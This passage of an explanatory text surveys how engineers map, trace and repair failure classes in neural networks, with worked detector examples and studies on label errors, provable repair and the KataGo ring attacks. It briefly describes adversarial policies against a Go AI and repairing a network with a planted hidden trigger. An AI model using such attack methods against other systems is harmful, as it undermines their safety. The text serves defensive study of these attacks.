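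Such rules are often right when they apply, but each covers only some of the pictures. In one illustration from Formica and colleagues, 4,000 pictures contain the feature. One rule correctly picks out 2,900 of them and wrongly picks out 31 others, so its precision is 2,900 / 2,931, or 98.9%, and its recall is 2,900 / 4,000, or 72.5%. A second rule picks out the remaining 1,100 and wrongly picks out 221 others. Formica and colleagues combine the rules by accepting any picture that either one picks out, which raises recall to 100% and lowers precision to about 94%. In their tests, combining rules raised recall by about 26% for handwritten digits and 31% for images of lymphoma, and reduced precision by less than 1%.

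An engineer could use these rules to check whether the network registered a feature in the pictures it got wrong. If the rule for "pedestrian" holds in most of them, the fault probably lies in a later part of the network. However, someone has to think of the feature first, and Formica and colleagues did not test the rules on failures. The rules may also be unreliable. On TaxiNet, another network that guides a taxiing aircraft, rules from the original version of the method had an average precision of 77% and an average recall of 62%, and both ranged from 0 to 100%.

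### Searching around a known failure

With a simulator, engineers can also start from a single failure and look for the edges of the region around it. The two-unit pedestrian detector from earlier misses a pedestrian of height 0.5 at contrast 0.2, but the car brakes for one at 0.4. An engineer tries the midpoint, 0.3, and then the next midpoint, 0.35, and the detector misses both times. At 0.375 the car brakes. After three runs, the engineer knows that the upper edge of the region is between 0.35 and 0.375. Testing every contrast from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.025 would have taken 41 runs.

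Active search applies the same idea to many settings at once. The NASA tool that He and colleagues used fits a quick statistical model to the flight simulator runs so far and uses it to choose the next runs, mainly near the predicted border between safe and unsafe. It then updates the model with their results.

In one experiment, the tool varied the brightness and contrast of the camera on the runway aircraft. Each run lasted 1,500 pictures. The aircraft strayed furthest when the pictures were too bright, but the border between settings that caused failures and those that didn't was curved, so no single brightness limit would describe it. In most of the failed runs, the aircraft veered left and ended up on the grass.

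Another experiment placed a black square, ten pixels wide, on the picture to imitate dirt or an insect on the lens. In most positions the square made little difference, but near the horizon or the aircraft's front wheel it caused large errors. This is much more useful than knowing only that dirt on the lens can cause failures, because engineers can now look for a way to protect those parts of the view. However, the experiment tested only one size of square, and dirt might matter in other places when the light is poor.

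These maps show where the system fails but not how much of the space fails. The share of failed runs in an active search is a poor estimate of that, because the tool picks many settings near the border. Engineers can instead choose settings at random, or use the fitted model to predict the result for evenly spread settings. With the two-unit detector, the car fails to brake in 23% of all combinations of contrast and height. An engineer who ran 1,000 random combinations would usually estimate this share to within three percentage points. But if only 0.1% of the space failed, 1,000 random runs would have a 37% chance of finding no failures.

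The share also depends on which settings engineers include. If they leave out pedestrians who appear shorter than 0.4, the share for the two-unit detector falls from 23% to about 7%. Some combinations are much more common on the road than others, so neither figure is the chance of missing a pedestrian there. A search that starts from one failure may also map the region around it well but miss a separate region of failures.

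### Tracing the class to the training data

Once engineers can describe a failure class, they can look for similar examples in the training data, but sometimes there are none. IEE's head-position network learned from six simulated faces, and its accuracy fell from 94% on those faces to 44% on a seventh. HUDD found two groups of failures with visible white teeth, which none of the training pictures showed. Adding pictures of teeth might fix that, but more pictures would not help the gaze network with an eye looking straight ahead, because the network has no correct label for that case. Engineers would have to add one.

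In other cases the examples exist but have the wrong labels. If the people who labelled street pictures often overlooked pedestrians in dark coats, the network will learn to overlook them too. One way to find such errors is to train a network on part of the data and list the remaining pictures where its confident prediction differs from the label. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied this method to ten widely used test sets. People who checked the lists confirmed about half of the suspected errors, and the researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of all the labels were wrong.

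A network can also learn a false cue from correct labels. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the others. The chance that the network would score a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it was 0.931 for new X-rays from the same two institutions but only 0.815 for X-rays from Indiana.

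Ranking the X-rays by institution alone would have scored 0.861 on the two original sources. Networks could also identify the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays, partly from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. When Zech and colleagues made pneumonia equally common in the training data from both institutions, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the original sources, which is strong evidence that the difference in pneumonia rates had caused the problem. The likely failure class is therefore pneumonia in X-rays that look as if they come from a place where it is rare, which would be hard to infer from a single missed case.

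The same problem appeared again in networks that detect COVID-19 from X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks did very well on X-rays from their training sources and much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks relied partly on text markers and on the position of patients' shoulders.

Engineers who don't know what to look for can score each training example by its influence, which is how much the output would change if the example had not been there. In the invented one-unit detector, the training step on the plastic bag lowered the score of the pedestrian in the dark coat from 0.021 to −0.1, an influence of −0.121. But the bag's label was correct, and without that step the car would brake for plastic bags. A harmful influence on one decision is therefore a reason to examine an example,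 but it doesn't prove that the example should be removed.

Because retraining without each example in turn is impractical, most methods estimate influence from gradients. For large networks, these estimates have often matched actual retraining poorly. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) got much closer by calculating how each example affected the whole course of training. The method has to work back through the training run for each output engineers want to explain, and it needs the exact order of the examples and the other random choices made during training. An outside investigator with only the finished weights therefore could not use it after a failure, though a company that had kept those records could.

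## Repairing the network and counting what it breaks

Once engineers know which situations a network fails in, they can retrain it, change one of its layers, adjust a few of its weights, or leave it unchanged and add a safeguard around it. Any of these fixes can stop the original failures but cause new ones in other situations, as the correction for the plastic bag did in the invented one-unit detector.

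*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) explains when developers choose each way of changing a network. They retrain it when the training data or process is flawed, for example when a type of picture is missing. They change one layer when that layer has learned poorly. They adjust a few neurons when engineers can trace the errors to those neurons, and researchers generally consider this method quicker and less disruptive. A safeguard around the network is useful when the failure has to stop before a repair is ready.

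### Retraining on chosen or generated pictures

The simplest repair is to collect more pictures like the failing ones, label them and train the network on them. But after a failure in service, engineers may have only a few such pictures. *DeepRepair* (2020) uses those few to make more with style transfer, which redraws one picture with the visual texture of another.

Suppose a detector fails on 20 pictures taken through a wet lens. DeepRepair builds a style-transfer model from those pictures to capture the streaks and blur, then applies that style to ordinary training pictures. The new versions keep their original labels, because the style doesn't change which objects are in a picture. Engineers then fine-tune the detector on them, which means continuing its training from the existing weights instead of starting again. The method suits failures caused by noise or weather. It would probably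 do little to fix failures on a person pushing a bicycle, because the difficulty there is the unusual object.

HUDD and Apricot retrain the network in other ways. HUDD chooses new training pictures that resemble its groups of failures. Apricot trains 20 versions of the network on different parts of the training data. It then moves the original network's weights towards those of the versions that handle the failing pictures correctly and away from those of the versions that don't.

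Retraining can change every weight in the network, which risks new errors. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) adds that companies may have lost the original training data or had to delete it for privacy reasons. If engineers then fine-tune on the new pictures alone, the network can forget much of what it learned from the old ones.

### Changing one layer under constraints

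Provable repair calculates new weights for a network instead of retraining it. Engineers list the outputs they require for certain inputs, and software finds the smallest change to one layer's weights that produces them. This is easiest for a last layer that only computes weighted sums, because the output then changes linearly with each weight. Each requirement becomes a linear inequality, and together they form a linear program, which standard software can solve even with thousands of inequalities.

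The two-unit detector from earlier is small enough to repair by hand. It computes A = 2 × contrast + height − 1 and B = height − 2 × contrast, replaces negative values with zero, and gives the score A + B − 0.2. It misses pedestrians of height 0.5 at contrasts 0.2 and 0.3. An engineer wants both pedestrians to score at least 0.05 and the plastic bag, with contrast 0.3 and height 0.3, to score no more than −0.05.

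If only the last layer may change, the score becomes a × A + b × B − k, where a and b start at 1 and k starts at 0.2. The first pedestrian has A = 0 and B = 0.1, the second has A = 0.1 and B = 0, and the bag has zero for both. The requirements are therefore:

0.1b − k ≥ 0.05

0.1a − k ≥ 0.05

−k ≤ −0.05

The smallest total change lowers k from 0.2 to 0.05 and leaves a and b unchanged. Both pedestrians then score 0.05 and the bag scores −0.05, as required.

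That guarantee covers only three pictures. For a pedestrian of the same height with contrast 0.25, halfway between the two repaired ones, A and B are both zero. The score is −0.05, so the car still doesn't brake.

Engineers can instead require a guarantee over a whole region, such as every contrast from 0.2 to 0.3 at height 0.5. The region contains infinitely many pedestrians, but the score follows a straight line between the points where a unit switches on or off. It is therefore enough to check the ends of each line, at contrasts 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3. At 0.25 the requirement is −k ≥ 0.05, which contradicts the requirement for the bag, so no change to the last layer can satisfy both. The last layer receives two zeros for both this pedestrian and the bag, so it must give them the same score.

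An earlier layer might still be repairable, but changing its weights also changes when its units switch on, so the output no longer changes linearly with the weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur solved this by keeping two copies of the weights, an old one that determines which units are on and a new one that determines their values. Because only the new copy changes, the switching points stay where they were and the problem is a linear program again.

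In the example, one such repair adds 0.25 to each of the units A and B when that unit is on. Every pedestrian in the region then scores at least 0.05, and the bag keeps its score of −0.2 because both units are off. But a faint, low kerb with contrast 0.05 and height 0.2 used to score −0.1 and now scores 0.15, so the car brakes for it. Both units are still off for a slightly shorter pedestrian, with height 0.49 and contrast 0.25, so the car still does not brake for them.

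A provable repair thus guarantees the required output for every named point, or for every point in a named region. It also guarantees that no smaller change to that layer's weights would work, and if the software reports that no repair exists, none exists in that layer. It doesn't guarantee anything about similar inputs that weren't named or about inputs the network used to handle correctly. Keeping the weight change small makes widespread damage less likely but doesn't rule it out. Region guarantees also require piecewise-linear activation functions, and in practice the regions can have only one or two dimensions.

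Sotoudeh and Thakur compared their method with fine-tuning in three tests. In the first, they repaired a photograph classifier on 752 pictures that such networks often get wrong. In the second, they repaired a digit classifier on 100 digits, covering every amount of fog from a clear version of each digit to a foggy one. In the third, they repaired a small network that advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, but that broke a safety rule in some situations. Where the table gives two figures, they come from repairing two different layers for provable repair, and from two different training settings for fine-tuning.

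| Test | Measure | Provable repair | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | Accuracy lost on ordinary pictures | 5.3 points | 15.4 or 13.4 points |
| Foggy digits | Accuracy on new foggy digits (19.5% before) | 62.4% or 65.5% | 57.2% or 79.5% |
| Foggy digits | Accuracy lost on clear digits | 2.4 or 5.9 points | 31.4 or 3.2 points |
| Collision avoidance | Similar failures mended, out of 5,466 | 5,176 | 5,250 |
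| Collision avoidance | Correct cases broken, out of 5,466 | 0 | 650 |

The aircraft result is the best argument for provable repair, because fine-tuning fixed slightly more failures but broke 650 cases. But the guarantee covered only ten flat slices through a five-dimensional space, and 290 of the similar failures remained. On the foggy digits, fine-tuning with well-chosen settings did better on new pictures than provable repair. With other settings it did very badly, and engineers can't always tell in advance which settings will work. The 5.3-point loss on photographs may understate the damage, since Sotoudeh and Thakur reported the layer that lost least on those same ordinary pictures. With all 752 pictures, they found a repair in seven of the ten layers they tried, proved that none existed in two, and ran out of time on the other.

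Later methods extend these guarantees. REASSURE, from *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), adds a small patch network that acts around each failing input. PRoViT repairs vision transformers, a newer type of image network, and guarantees correct answers on a chosen set of images. It changes only the last layer to keep the calculation manageable. *WARP* (2026) repairs inner layers of language models with guarantees. Methods with guarantees still tend to scale poorly to large networks.

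### Adjusting a few suspect weights

Search-based methods give up the guarantee and look for weights that seem responsible for the errors. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), designed for transformers, starts with one set of images the network classifies correctly and another with the type of error engineers want to fix. It scores each neuron in one layer by multiplying a measure of how differently the neuron varies between the two sets by a measure of how active it is on the errors.

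RepTran then scores each weight attached to those neurons. It considers how much the weight influences the output and how strongly the error depends on it, and multiplies both by the neuron's score. The 472 weights with the highest combined scores, out of about 4.7 million in the layer, become the suspects. To find new values for them, RepTran creates many candidate sets of values, mixes them, and keeps the better ones over up to 50 rounds. It ranks them by this measure:

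fitness = average credit on correct pictures + 10 × average credit on target errors

A picture gets a credit of 1 if the network classifies it correctly and less than 1 if not. Suppose the network classifies 9,000 pictures correctly and the repair targets 20 errors. Each error then has a weight of 10/20, or 0.5, while each correctly classified picture has a weight of 1/9,000. If the credits change by similar amounts, fixing one error outweighs breaking more than 4,000 correct classifications.

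In 18 tests on photographs, RepTran repaired 74.7% of the target errors on average, compared with 17.1% for an older method, Arachne. It also broke more of the images the network had previously gotten right, 1.5% compared with 0.2%. The repair and breakage rates are percentages of very different totals. In the test with the highest repair rate, RepTran repaired about 20 of 21 target errors and broke about 80 of the some 9,100 images the network had gotten right (0.9%).

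Ishimoto and colleagues consider the trade-off reasonable. It could be if the 20 fixed errors were dangerous and the 80 new ones harmless, but the break rate counts every broken picture equally. RepTran may also have fixed errors outside the target group, so the net loss may be smaller than 60 pictures. The result shows that changing 0.01% of a layer's weights can alter many decisions.

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to choose which neurons to repair. In its main example, an attacker has planted a hidden trigger in a network. The software compares each neuron's contribution with that in a clean version of the network, then searches for new weights for the neurons that differ most. The repairs typically reduce accuracy by less than 2%. After a crash, however, there may be no clean version to compare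 with, because the flaw may have been there since the original training.

Another method, NeuRecover, searches for weights that changed between the current network and a version, saved earlier in training, that handled the failing picture correctly. This would work for the one-unit detector, because the version saved before the last training step would have braked for the pedestrian in the dark coat.

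### Networks damaged on the way into service

Before changing what a network has learned, engineers should check that the vehicle was running the network they trained. Software that moves a network to another computer can reverse the order of the colour channels or flip patterns of weights, and the damaged network still produces plausible outputs.

In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted faults like these in vision networks and asked an AI agent, built on the language model Claude Opus 5.5, to find and undo the faults by editing the weights. The agent could run the network in up to 50 batches but had no undamaged copy, and in most tests the researchers did not tell it whether anything was wrong. It recovered at least 80% of the lost performance in 123 of 162 runs on faulty networks and edited none of the 21 fault-free networks.

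Successful repair depended much more on the diagnosis than on the editing. The agent repaired the network in 115 of the 124 runs where it identified the fault correctly, and in none of the 13 where it was wrong. The researchers, who knew the types of fault, afterwards wrote an ordinary script that repaired 30 of 48 networks, while the agent repaired 33. On five new types of fault, the agent repaired all 15 networks and the same script repaired only four.

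The agent did worse on object detection, the task closest to driving, repairing seven of 15. The detector's stored statistics did not match its normal activity, so the agent had no reliable standard for comparison. A company that still has the original file should compare it directly with the current one, as Li and colleagues recommend. The faults they tested could also be reversed exactly or almost exactly, for example by flipping the weights back, but a detector that never learned to recognise people in dark coats has no earlier state to restore.

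### Adding a rule or monitor around the network

Engineers can also add safeguards without changing the network's weights. The quickest is a tighter operating limit, such as not letting the runway system that He and colleagues tested steer after 1 p.m. Another is a rule that uses information from elsewhere in the vehicle. If the car with the two-unit detector also had a laser sensor, engineers could program the car to slow down whenever the laser detected something more than a metre tall in its path and the camera network's score was below zero.

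To write such a rule, engineers choose a trigger that covers the failure class, then a response that is reasonably safe even when the trigger is wrong. They then replay recorded drives to count how often the rule would activate. Suppose the laser rule would have activated 50 times in 1,000 hours, twice for pedestrians the camera network had missed. The other 48 activations would be unnecessary, or about one every 21 hours. That rate might be acceptable for gentle slowing but not for an emergency stop on a motorway.

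A monitor can also be learned. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe an earlier method that trains one model to predict when the original network will be wrong and another to answer in those cases. A learned monitor can cover failures that nobody can describe in a rule, but it will also miss some. A hand-written rule is much easier to trace after the next failure. It cannot change the network's existing outputs, but it can still make the car behave worse, for example by braking unexpectedly in front of a lorry.

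### What 16 methods mended and broke

Developers usually test their repair methods on data they chose themselves, so the results are hard to compare. In a study published at a software engineering conference in April 2026, You and colleagues tested 16 methods under the same conditions: six that retrain the network, two that change layers and eight that adjust neurons. They used one dataset of handwritten digits, one of faces, two of small photographs, and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

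The repair rate is the share of originally wrong test inputs that the repaired network gets right. A regression is an input that was right before the repair and is wrong after it, and the negative flip rate is the share of all test inputs that are regressions. These are the averages:

| Kind of method | Repair rate | Relative change in accuracy | Negative flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
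| Changing a layer | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Adjusting neurons | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

Adjusting neurons caused errors on nearly as many inputs the network had handled correctly as retraining did, and it fixed about half as large a share of the existing errors.

On the digits, the original network was right on 97.90% of 5,000 test images, so it was wrong on 105. DeepRepair corrected 22.54% of those, or about 24. Its negative flip rate was 0.37%, so 18 or 19 images that had been classified correctly were now wrong. Subtracting these gives a net gain of about five images, which agrees with the reported rise in accuracy from 97.90% to 98.01%. More than 40 answers changed between right and wrong, which the change in accuracy alone does not show.

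The printed formula for the repair rate divides by all test inputs, but the reported values make sense only if the rate is a share of the inputs the network got wrong. Under the printed formula, DeepRepair's rate would mean that it repaired 1,127 images, although the network got only 105 wrong.

The more accurate a network already is, the fewer regressions it takes to cancel a repair. The change in accuracy is:

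repair rate × share originally wrong − negative flip rate

On the digits, DeepRepair's repair rate could raise accuracy by at most 0.47 percentage points (0.2254 × 2.1%). A negative flip rate above 0.47% would have made the network less accurate overall.

I-REPAIR, which adjusts neurons, can break far more predictions than it corrects. On one set of small photographs, the original network was wrong on 689 of 5,000 images. I-REPAIR corrected 19.59% of these, or about 135, but its negative flip rate of 7.36% means that it got about 368 images wrong that the original network had got right. Judged only by its repair rate, it would have looked nearly as good as DeepRepair did on the digits.

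The averages favour retraining somewhat. They leave out five cases in which a method cut accuracy by more than 10%, all of them using retraining. The figures for changing a layer come from only two methods and six results. Across the whole study, methods fixed more than 5% of the errors without reducing accuracy in only 11 of 63 cases, and ten of those used retraining.

You and colleagues also measured how easily small deliberate changes to a picture could fool each repaired network, and how differently the network treated groups of people or pictures. HUDD was among the best methods for accuracy but made networks easier to fool on every dataset. 3M-DNN, a layer method, increased the unfairness measure for faces by 44%, while INNER, which adjusts neurons, reduced it by 34%. No method was in the top group on every measure.

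Repairs also worked less well on larger networks. Apricot fixed more than 70% of the errors an eight-layer network made on the digits, but only 2.62% of those a 69-layer network made on one set of photographs. On ImageNet, where the network had 249 layers, Apricot was one of the methods that cut accuracy by more than 10%. The study tested only image classifiers, none of them transformers, so its results can't show how these methods would perform on a network that tracks pedestrians in video or plans a car's path.

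Running the original and repaired networks together and averaging their confidence can limit regressions. Suppose a picture shows a pedestrian, and the original network is 90% confident of this but the repaired one is only 40% confident. The average is 65%, so the answer stays right. For a pedestrian the original missed, the figures might be 30% and 80%, and the average of 55% preserves the repair. In tests by You and colleagues on a repaired face classifier, this and similar methods reduced regressions and kept accuracy fairly high. However, a car would have to run both networks, and the flaw in the repaired one would remain.

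### Why developers rarely use these tools

*Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 developers from different industries. The later comparison of 16 methods cites these interviews for two reasons why companies don't adopt repair tools. Developers don't trust the published results, because each method has its own datasets and test conditions. They also fear that a tool will correct some errors but make the network less robust or less fair, or spoil answers that users already rely on.

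Both worries are reasonable. Some original evaluations, including DeepRepair's, used test or validation data in ways that can make a repair look better than it is. The comparison also confirmed that repairs often have side effects. A doctor who has learned when to trust a diagnostic network may not notice when an update makes it wrong on cases it used to get right.

Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, interviewed four academic researchers who maintain networks, so their findings are preliminary. The participants relied heavily on printed values, their own scripts and manual checks. One found that a network was poor at recognising names from a particular ethnic group, collected more data with such names, and retrained the network. Participants doubted that a single tool could test, debug and repair a network, because it would have to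 make too many assumptions about data that keeps changing.

Companies may be more willing to use a repair method that lets them choose what must not break. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) describes a trial at Fujitsu, where engineers adapted NeuRecover to update networks trained on pictures of cars for security uses, and suppressed regressions for one chosen class. DistrRep, another method that adjusts neurons, prioritizes the most serious mistakes. A car using a network repaired this way might stop for plastic bags slightly more often but overlook fewer pedestrians. DistrRep was tested on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes.

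## Why similar failures survive a repair

The invented one-unit detector can pass a test on the failure that prompted a repair and still be dangerous. Its score is 2 × contrast + height − 1, and the car does not brake for the pedestrian in the dark coat because her score is −0.1. Suppose an engineer raises the constant from −1 to −0.85:

| In the road | Contrast | Height | Score before | Score after | What the car does now |
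| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian in the dark coat | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.05 | Brakes, correctly |
| Fainter pedestrian | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.15 | Still fails to brake |
| Harmless shadow | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 | Brakes needlessly |
| Plastic bag | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.05 | Brakes needlessly |

Before the repair, the car missed every pedestrian of height 0.5 whose contrast was 0.25 or less. Now it misses those whose contrast is 0.175 or less, which is 70% of the old range. Raising the constant further, enough to make the car brake for the fainter pedestrian, would also make it brake for the shadow and the bag, because without the constant her total is 0.7 and theirs are 0.9 each.

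Changing the weights works better. With a weight of 1 for contrast, 3 for height and a constant of −1.4, the scores in the table become 0.3, 0.2, −0.7 and −0.2, which all give the correct decision. The car then brakes for every pedestrian of height 0.5, even at zero contrast. But both repairs fix the original failure, so a test on that failure alone can't show which one the engineer made.

### Learning the examples without learning the class

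Some of the clearest experiments on this problem come from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. Amateurs can beat this program, but it won 97% of its games against KataGo. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a danger KataGo did not recognise. One of the researchers learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

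Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developer had already begun one of them in December 2022, starting a small share of practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions with such rings. The original attacker then stopped winning. But when Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired network, it won with a slightly different ring. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the latest attacks, but after further training the attacker beat the May 2024 network with another ring.

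Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and then a new attacker trained against KataGo. KataGo usually learned to beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones.

In the other repair, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, and its developer had suspected that this caused the weakness.

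New attackers beat all three repairs by capturing rings. The results depend on how many positions the repaired program examined before each move, because more searching helps it notice danger:

| Repair | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ring examples, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring examples, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
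| Nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against the same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo is already superhuman when it examines 64 positions per move, so these wins came against a strong opponent. The repairs made attacks harder. At 4,096 positions, the original attacker won 97% of games against the unrepaired network, while the separately trained attacker won 4% against the network repaired over nine rounds. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, reports that raising the number of positions to 65,536 cut the attacker's wins against the December 2023 network from 65% to 27%. But the separately trained attacker won 81% of games at the lower setting after training with less than 5% of the computing used for the repaired network.

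### Small differences that people overlook

The rings of stones that beat KataGo look much alike to a person. They differ in size, position and the stones inside them, but Tseng and colleagues found that people can defend against all of them about equally easily. KataGo could defend against one kind of ring and still lose to another. An engineer who collects "similar" pictures for a repair usually judges similarity by eye, and may miss differences that affect the network's output.

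Image networks can also fail on pictures extremely close to ones they handle correctly. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, linked these failures to ordinary errors on noisy pictures. They added random noise to a picture many times and counted how often the network was wrong. For a linear model, one that only computes a weighted sum, the error rate determines how far the original picture is from the nearest error:

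distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the change to each pixel value, and Φ⁻¹ converts the error rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.1 and the model is wrong on 1% of noisy copies, Φ⁻¹ is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. A small colour photograph with 3,072 pixel values is typically 5.54 away from its noisy copies (0.1 × √3,072). The nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the noisy copies on which the model fails, because random changes mostly cancel out, as in the earlier example with 10,000 pixels.

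The formula also shows that a repair may do little to remove errors close to the original picture. If retraining cuts the error rate on noisy copies from 1% to 0.1%, the distance from the original picture to the nearest error grows only from 0.23 to 0.31. At an error rate of one in a million, that distance is still only 0.48, less than a tenth of the distance to a typical noisy copy.

Ford and colleagues found that the formula's predictions were close for most of their test pictures, even though real networks are not linear. In one example, a network mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The formula predicted such an error at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189.

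They also found that a network trained on noisy pictures was right on 57% of photographs with severe noise, but on only 10% in a version of the same test saved as compressed JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference. If a vehicle's recorder compresses its images, a repair that works on the recordings may not work on the live camera picture, or the other way round.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, give some reason to worry less about the nearest errors. On a controlled visual task, they found worst-case errors almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. When they allowed only pictures that belonged to the task, 90% of those errors disappeared. The rest were mostly near the true border between two classes, where people find the pictures hard too. Many of a detector's nearby errors may therefore never occur on a road. But nobody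 can list exactly which pictures can occur on a road, and rain, dirt and compression all add more. Engineers should still test for these errors after a repair, because a repair can make them more common, as You and colleagues found with HUDD.

### Switching to another false cue

The better repair of the one-unit detector relies less on contrast and more on height. This fixes the failure on dark coats, but suppose the steam rising from a manhole has contrast 0.05 and height 0.6. The original detector scores the steam −0.3 and the repaired one scores it 0.45, so the car now brakes for it.

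In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested whether real networks shift from one cue to another in this way. They pasted 8,000 pictures of vehicles onto backgrounds and added another object beside each vehicle. The network had to distinguish "urban" vehicles, such as hatchbacks, from "country" ones, such as trucks. In training, 95% of the urban vehicles had an urban background and 95% had an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country vehicles had country backgrounds and country objects, such as cows, at the same rates. Only 20 training pictures showed a vehicle with both a background and an object of the opposite type.

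The DI method is meant to remove a false cue by using labels that identify it in each training picture. This table shows how many percentage points lower each network's accuracy was on unusual pictures than on pictures like those in training. A negative number means accuracy was higher on the unusual pictures.

| Training | Usual accuracy | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
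| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| DI, backgrounds labelled | 94.7% | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| DI, objects labelled | 94.2% | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
| DI, both labelled | 89.0% | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

When only the backgrounds were labelled, DI removed the network's reliance on them, but the loss from an unusual object more than doubled. The object still predicted the right answer 95% of the time, so relying on it still improved accuracy during training. The repair did help on pictures where both cues were misleading, cutting the loss from 69.2 to 25.2 points. Whether it made the network safer overall would depend on which kinds of unusual pictures were most common in use.

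Labelling both cues nearly eliminated the problem but lowered usual accuracy by 8.6 points. It also requires knowing about both cues in advance. Methods that try to infer a false cue from what a network learns early in training often found only one. After one pass through the data, the network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After a second pass, both figures were about 71%, so the cue such a method finds depends on how long the network has been trained.

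Li and colleagues also found a false cue that nobody had planted. Many pictures of cardboard cartons in ImageNet have a Chinese watermark. When they put a similar watermark on every test picture, the accuracy of a widely used network fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the network classified a goldfish as a carton. Training on restyled pictures, which reduces reliance on texture, seemed to make the network rely slightly more on the watermark. Adding the watermark raised accuracy on pictures of cartons by 36 points after this training, compared with 30 before. However, ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the difference is three pictures. The experiment with vehicles gives much stronger evidence that reducing reliance on one false cue increases reliance on another.

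*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, still listed the interaction between several false cues as a problem for future research, especially when the cues are unknown. Tools for finding false cues have improved since then, but a repair based on the 2026 audio software described earlier would leave one of the four false cues in place and might strengthen it.

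### A second fault behind the same failure

A repair can fix one fault completely and leave another that produces the same result. This is true of scenes as well as networks. Using simulated obstacles, Yaacov and colleagues found that a crash can have several causes, each sufficient on its own.

KataGo had such a fault. To look for weaknesses unrelated to the rings, Tseng and colleagues trained an early version of the attacker, which had not yet learned to exploit the rings, against the December 2023 network. The trained attacker won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. KataGo kept giving away two stones for no benefit when a rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing.

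In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer reported that changing the rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions. The rule almost never matters, and similar arrangements of stones come up harmlessly in ordinary games. The developer's best guess is that the network had learned to treat all such arrangements as harmless. More examples of rings would not have corrected this. Someone who counted only lost games would have mistaken the two classes of failure for one.

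The new weakness was easier to overcome by searching more positions, because the trouble came only two or three moves later. A safeguard may therefore work well against one fault and poorly against another, even if both faults lose the game.

### Too many kinds of rare event

The developer also explained why KataGo's weakness to rings has been so hard to remove. Rings vary in size, in the space inside them, in whether the stones they enclose can survive, and in many other ways. If eight such features had three possibilities each, there would be 6,561 kinds of ring. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but they come up often when KataGo plays against itself. Rings are rare in those games, so the network has too little data to learn them well. Each attacker finds one or two of the resulting weaknesses and doesn't need to find more once it is winning.

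Driving may have the same problem. Suppose a fleet has 50 common types of failure, each accounting for 1% of failures, and 5,000 rare types, each accounting for 0.01%. Repairing all the common types halves the number of failures. Repairing 50 of the rare types then removes only 1% of what remains, even if every repair works perfectly.

Engineers can use the standard Good–Turing method to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new type. The estimate is the share of failures so far that are the only one of their type. In this fleet, that would be about 68 of the first 100, so the engineers would expect about two-thirds of their next failures to be unfamiliar. The estimate depends on how finely they divide failures into types.

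This argument assumes that a repair fixes only the type of failure that prompted it. If each of the 50 repairs also fixed 99 related types, they could cover all 5,000. The number of types each repair fixes therefore matters more than the number of repairs. The robotaxi recalls of 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence of how well repairs carry over to related failures on real roads.

### Repairs that carried over

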